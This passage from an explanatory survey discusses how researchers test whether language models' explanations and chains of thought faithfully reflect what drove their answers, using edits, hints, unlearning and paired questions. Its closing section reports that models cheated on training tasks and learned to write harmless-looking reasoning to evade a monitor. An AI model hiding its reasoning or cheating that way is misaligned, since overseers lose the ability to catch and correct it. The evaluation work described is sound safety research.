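They also tried asking the model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those words. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words that people had marked as evidence. The paper states that it also made the edits less likely to reverse the answer, but in its results table, the edits reversed the answer more often than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons. They reversed it less often for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. For those models, the edits looked more sensible to people but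 described the model less accurately.

A practical remedy is to check the change before showing it to anyone. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, 2025) proposes having the model suggest several changes, using settings that make them more varied, and keeping one that works. The user then gets a true statement about the model's behaviour. But the evaluator shouldn't count this as evidence that the model understood itself, because the check removed its wrong suggestions.

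### Finding the contrast from outside

Software can also search for a change to the input without prompting the model for an explanation. MiCE, a method from 2021, looks for the smallest edit to a text that makes a classifier choose a particular alternative label.

Applying this idea to a chatbot is harder because its response is free text, with no label to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, instead let the user choose a score that compares the new response with the original. The score might measure whether the two contradict each other or which is more helpful. Their method, CELL, works in five steps:

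1. Split the prompt into pieces of one to three words.
2. Hide a piece and have another language model fill the gap.
3. Send the edited prompts to the model under test.
4. Score the new responses and continue from the most promising edits.
5. Stop when a score passes a chosen threshold or the search reaches its limit on questions to the model.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite answer when the prompt asked about conservatism instead of right-wing conservatism. The word "right-wing" therefore seems to have affected the original answer, whether or not the model's explanation would have mentioned it.

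The researchers tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions, with the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. CELL found an edit that led to a contradictory response for 58% to 79% of the prompts, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. The edits averaged 19% to 32% of the prompt's length in words. Edits that led to a less helpful response were easier to find, with success rates of 88% to 95%.

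They also asked the 8-billion model to write its own edit, with as few changes as possible. The model's edits led to a contradiction 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL's. The comparison favored CELL, because it could try many edits while the model had one attempt. CELL had also searched for responses that a contradiction detector would flag, and a detector of the same type scored the results.

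CELL doesn't test self-explanations, but an evaluator could check whether the model's stated reasons mention the words that CELL changed, such as "right-wing".

In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021), Paranjape and colleagues gave language models sentence patterns for comparing two possible answers and had the models complete them. A completed sentence might state that peanuts are usually salty while raisins are sweet. Using these sentences to choose an answer improved accuracy on two sets of common-sense questions, but that improvement doesn't show that the sentences faithfully describe how the model chose.

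### Controls for an edit-and-ask-again test

An evaluator who wants to run one of these tests should take the following precautions:

1. Read the original text first. If it already contains the fact that the model called missing, the reason is false and there is nothing to add.
2. Choose the main comparison before collecting any answers, and correct for the number of comparisons. Repeat the analysis without each model in turn to see whether one of them accounts for the result.
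3. Ask the original question again without an edit. Rastogi set the models to pick the most likely next word every time, and all 1,264 repeats matched the original choice. With ordinary settings, the evaluator needs many responses to each version, as Matton and colleagues collected.
4. Put the changed question in a new session, so that the model can't see its earlier answer or the answer the change should produce.
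5. Add an irrelevant sentence of similar length and fluency in the same place. Check whether either sentence names another option. In Rastogi's test, 28.0% of the relevant sentences did, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. In this case the mismatch probably hid part of the effect, because the main odds ratio was higher in cases where neither sentence named another option.
6. Add both sentences to an option the model didn't mention, to measure how much the location matters.
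7. Check whether the new fact changes the correct answer. A date of death could be good evidence in a question about who died later, so a switch might be a sensible response to it. Rastogi's main odds ratio was 2.25 for questions where an added date could matter in this way and 5.33 for the rest.
8. Read a sample of the responses and compare them with what the software recorded. Include plenty that name more than one option.
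9. When a model states the smallest change that would alter its answer, report validity and size together, and try smaller changes too. If it says that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have changed its answer, ask about 120 and 130 as well.

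## Comparing an explanation with the reasoning written before the answer

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. The driver's model might write, "A bridge has air beneath it and a road has ground. The ground is warmer, so the bridge will cool faster," and then answer "the bridge". If the driver then asks why, the model writes a self-explanation, which may make the same points.

Unlike the self-explanation, the chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may not. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. A model might have answered "the bridge" whatever it wrote beforehand. They call this post-hoc reasoning.

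Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on this assumption. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

### Three questions about the text

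| Question | Test on the bridge answer | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the reasoning text? | Change "the ground is warmer" to "the ground is colder" in the text, and see whether the model still says "the bridge". | Something the text doesn't mention may have led the model to write it. |
| Does the text mention what influenced the answer? | Reverse the two options. If the answer changes, look for the order of the options in the text. | There may be other influences that nobody tested. |
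| Does the final explanation match the text? | List the reasons in each and compare them. | Both may leave out the same influence. |

A chain of thought can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Suppose the model writes an argument for the bridge only because the driver named it first, and then bases its answer on that argument. Replacing the argument with one for the road would change the answer to "the road", so the answer depends on the text. But the text omits the order of the options, even though that order led the model to argue for the bridge.

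### A cue that the reasoning left out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They put worked examples in the prompt, with the options ordered so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. They then asked a new question and checked whether the model picked B.

According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed a pattern that favored answer B. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and they wrote detailed arguments for B even when it was wrong.

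Turpin and colleagues changed only the pattern, so the pattern clearly influenced the answers, and the reasoning left out this cause. The experiment doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. The reasoning may have led the models to B, as in the example of the bridge. Both models are long out of date, and the position tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a strong recent model is harder to influence this way, at least in English.

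### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the text. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then changed the text in four ways:

- **Cutting it short.** The model had to answer after none of the sentences, after one, after two and so on.
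- **Adding a mistake.** Another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the first model continued from there.
- **Replacing it with dots.** The model got a string of dots instead of reasoning.
- **Rewording it.** Another model paraphrased the text without seeing the question.

In one question about an imaginary people, the Huhulians, 30% own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning, even though the question still contained the correct figure of 24%.

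For the first two changes, the researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Change in accuracy from writing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
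| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions (AQuA), but on fewer than 10% of the questions in the three science sets. The gain in accuracy doesn't predict how much the answers depend on the reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except AQuA.

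Putting dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy on any dataset, so the model wasn't just using the extra length to do hidden calculations. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

The results of cutting the chain of thought and of adding mistakes to it are harder to interpret. A model may reach the same answer by several routes, so the text may still describe one of them even if the answer doesn't change. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and Barez and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour then becomes unpredictable. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

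### Removing the fact from the model

Deleting "the ground is warmer" from the text doesn't delete it from what the model learned in training. The model may supply the missing fact itself and answer as before. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model instead of the text. They used unlearning, which is extra training that makes a model less likely to produce particular information. Their method has four steps:

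1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. The researchers split the reasoning into sentences and make the model unlearn one of them.
3. They ask the question again, this time without letting the model write any reasoning.
4. They repeat this with each of the other sentences, starting from the original model every time. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain of thought as faithful.

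They applied the method to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with adding mistakes to the text. The table shows how often each method changed the answer on two of the four sets of questions:

| Model | OpenBookQA: unlearning | OpenBookQA: added mistake | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
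| Mistral 7B | 60% | 36% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3-mini | 46% | 38% | 22% | 50% |

Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tests that edit only the text may therefore miss some faithful reasoning.

However, the method doesn't test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. It used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without that reasoning, so the model didn't need it to reach its answer. The test can show that the reasoning mentions facts the model relies on anyway, but an explanation written after the answer could also mention them.

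Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as a minimum, because unlearning may fail or the model may reach the same answer another way. The percentages could also be too high, because unlearning a single sentence changed the model's answers to between 0.5% and 5.2% of other questions from the same set, and a chain of thought with several sentences has several chances to pass.

In a sample of 100 cases, people rated how strongly particular sentences supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the same sentences, so readers who look for the sentence that mattered most will often pick the wrong one.

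### Hints given to reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic put hints such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged them. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

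These rates depend heavily on the test. In a study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues also cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. This suggests that reasoning models are more likely to mention hints, but the difference between 39% and 59% for DeepSeek-R1 is a reason not to quote either figure as a property of the model.

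Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 35.5% for what Young calls consistency hints and 53.9% for sycophancy hints.

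The best of these models leaves out an influential hint about one time in ten. That is much better than the 2025 results, but still too often for a reader to assume there was no hint when the reasoning doesn't mention one. Even when a model mentions most hints, the rest of its reasoning could still be irrelevant to the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that hint tests are too strict. It takes chains of thought that failed a hint test and replaces each one with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the original reasoning as faithful, because the answer depended on it.

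This is a reasonable objection to calling such reasoning mere decoration, but it changes the question from whether the text mentions the hint to whether the text matters. Someone who reads the reasoning still won't learn that the hint led to it, which may be the most important thing to know when deciding whether to trust the answer.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence for testing separately whether reasoning changes a model's answer and whether it is faithful. Models were most likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they already strongly favoured that answer, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their preference was weak. An evaluator who looked for unfaithful reasoning only where the reasoning didn't change the answer would therefore miss many cases.

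### Ordinary questions without hints

Few users plant hints, so a model could fail these tests and still be faithful in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of plain questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is "yes" and to the other "no".

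They asked 15 models to reason step by step and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points on questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

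In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned about the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". It answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 responses to the second.

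| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the share they flagged for the best models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04% represents two pairs, and this version of the model gave no clear answer at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. A version with a much larger reasoning allowance did so on 6.5% of the questions and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs.

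Some of the contradictions could also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Each chain of thought could then be an accurate record of what the model recalled. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only a change in the facts. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as with the river, which is stronger evidence that the model favoured an answer and found an argument for it.

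### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is sound if its facts are true and its conclusion follows from them. A sound argument may have played no part in the answer, and a faithful record may reveal a bad reason. In the table, the model answers "the bridge" every time:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The text is "The bridge loses heat from below, so it ices first." Heat loss is what led the model to its answer. | The text is the same, but the model picks whichever option comes first. |
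| **Unsound** | The text is "The driver named the bridge first, so it must be the bridge." The model picks whichever option comes first. | The text is "The bridge has a warning sign, and signs cause ice." The model picks whichever option comes first. |

As before, someone has to reverse the options to tell the two sound cases apart. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that explanations like the unfaithful one, which are plausible but unfaithful, may be the worst kind. The unsound but faithful text is more useful than it looks, since the driver can see from it that the answer should be ignored.

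Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether faithful reasoning must be sound. They accept that it need not be, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then list soundness among the conditions that faithful reasoning must meet. It is safer to keep faithfulness and soundness separate. Otherwise an evaluator might reject an accurate record of a bad decision, even though that record exposes the problem.

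Sometimes an error in the text shows that the text is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The written steps don't lead to 13, so the model must have got it some other way. Anyone who checks the arithmetic can spot this without access to the model.

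Other cases are less clear. Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example with *n* = 2, which failed, then cited "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only *n* = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the written reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

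Arcuschin and colleagues call this unfaithful because the model presented a guess as a proof. The phrase about careful examination does misdescribe the work in the text. But recognising the error in a separate conversation doesn't show that the model recognised it while writing. The jump from one example to a general rule is certainly unsound, but it may be a faithful record of a poor inference.

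They conclude that reasoning text is better for finding answers to distrust than for certifying answers as correct.

### Whether the final explanation matches the reasoning

The explanation a user reads may differ from the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Suppose the model's chain of thought begins, "There's a well-known road sign that says bridges freeze first," and its final explanation mentions only heat loss. The explanation is sound, but it leaves out a reason the model wrote down. An evaluator can find such omissions by listing and comparing the reasons in each text, without running the model again.

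Since explanations are selective, the evaluator should check whether the explanation drops any reasons that the chain of thought treats as decisive. The evaluator should also look for reasons that appear only in the explanation. These are more suspicious, since the model may have added them to make the answer look better.

A match between the explanation and the earlier reasoning is weaker evidence about faithfulness than a mismatch. The earlier reasoning is in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so the model can paraphrase it. If the chain of thought never mentioned the order of the options, a matching explanation won't either, even if the order affected the answer. If a service shows only a summary of the reasoning, the evaluator is comparing the explanation with that summary, which is itself an explanation.

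Without a chain of thought, there is no written reasoning to compare with the explanation, and the explanation may contain errors that can be found only by examining the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined calculation with something like a memorised table of rough sums. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

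Researchers can also use prediction tests to compare the two kinds of text. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave observers the reasoning text instead of the explanation written for users.

### When a task needs written reasoning

A common reply to the hint experiments is that they test influences too simple to need reasoning. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without mentioning it, so the omission shows only that models can leave out simple influences. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, they have to appear in the text. Barez and colleagues attribute this argument to Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, and accept that reasoning may be more faithful on hard tasks.

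The addition problems that Lanham and colleagues set provide some evidence that models rely more on written reasoning when a task is harder for them. The model had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, and written reasoning changed the answer more often when there were more numbers. Larger models, which could do more of the sums without help, depended on the text less. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, reasoning also changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning is more faithful in languages with fewer resources for training models.

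This evidence shows that answers to hard questions depend more on the text, but not that the text mentions everything that influenced them. A model that needs ten written steps to solve a problem could still choose its method because of a hint and never mention the hint. The text may also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Dots didn't help in the 2023 experiment, but Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use such filler solved problems they had previously failed.

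The reply also applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. It doesn't help the driver, since a good model can identify which surface ices first without writing any reasoning.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is more persuasive evidence when the aim is to catch the model doing something harmful. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. The text can be incomplete as long as it reveals part of a harmful plan, and a complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the models' reasoning revealed that they were cheating on their training tasks. But when training also rewarded the models for reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor reading it, they learned to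 write harmless-looking text and continued to cheat.

Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators should therefore repeat these tests on each new model instead of relying on the previous model's results.
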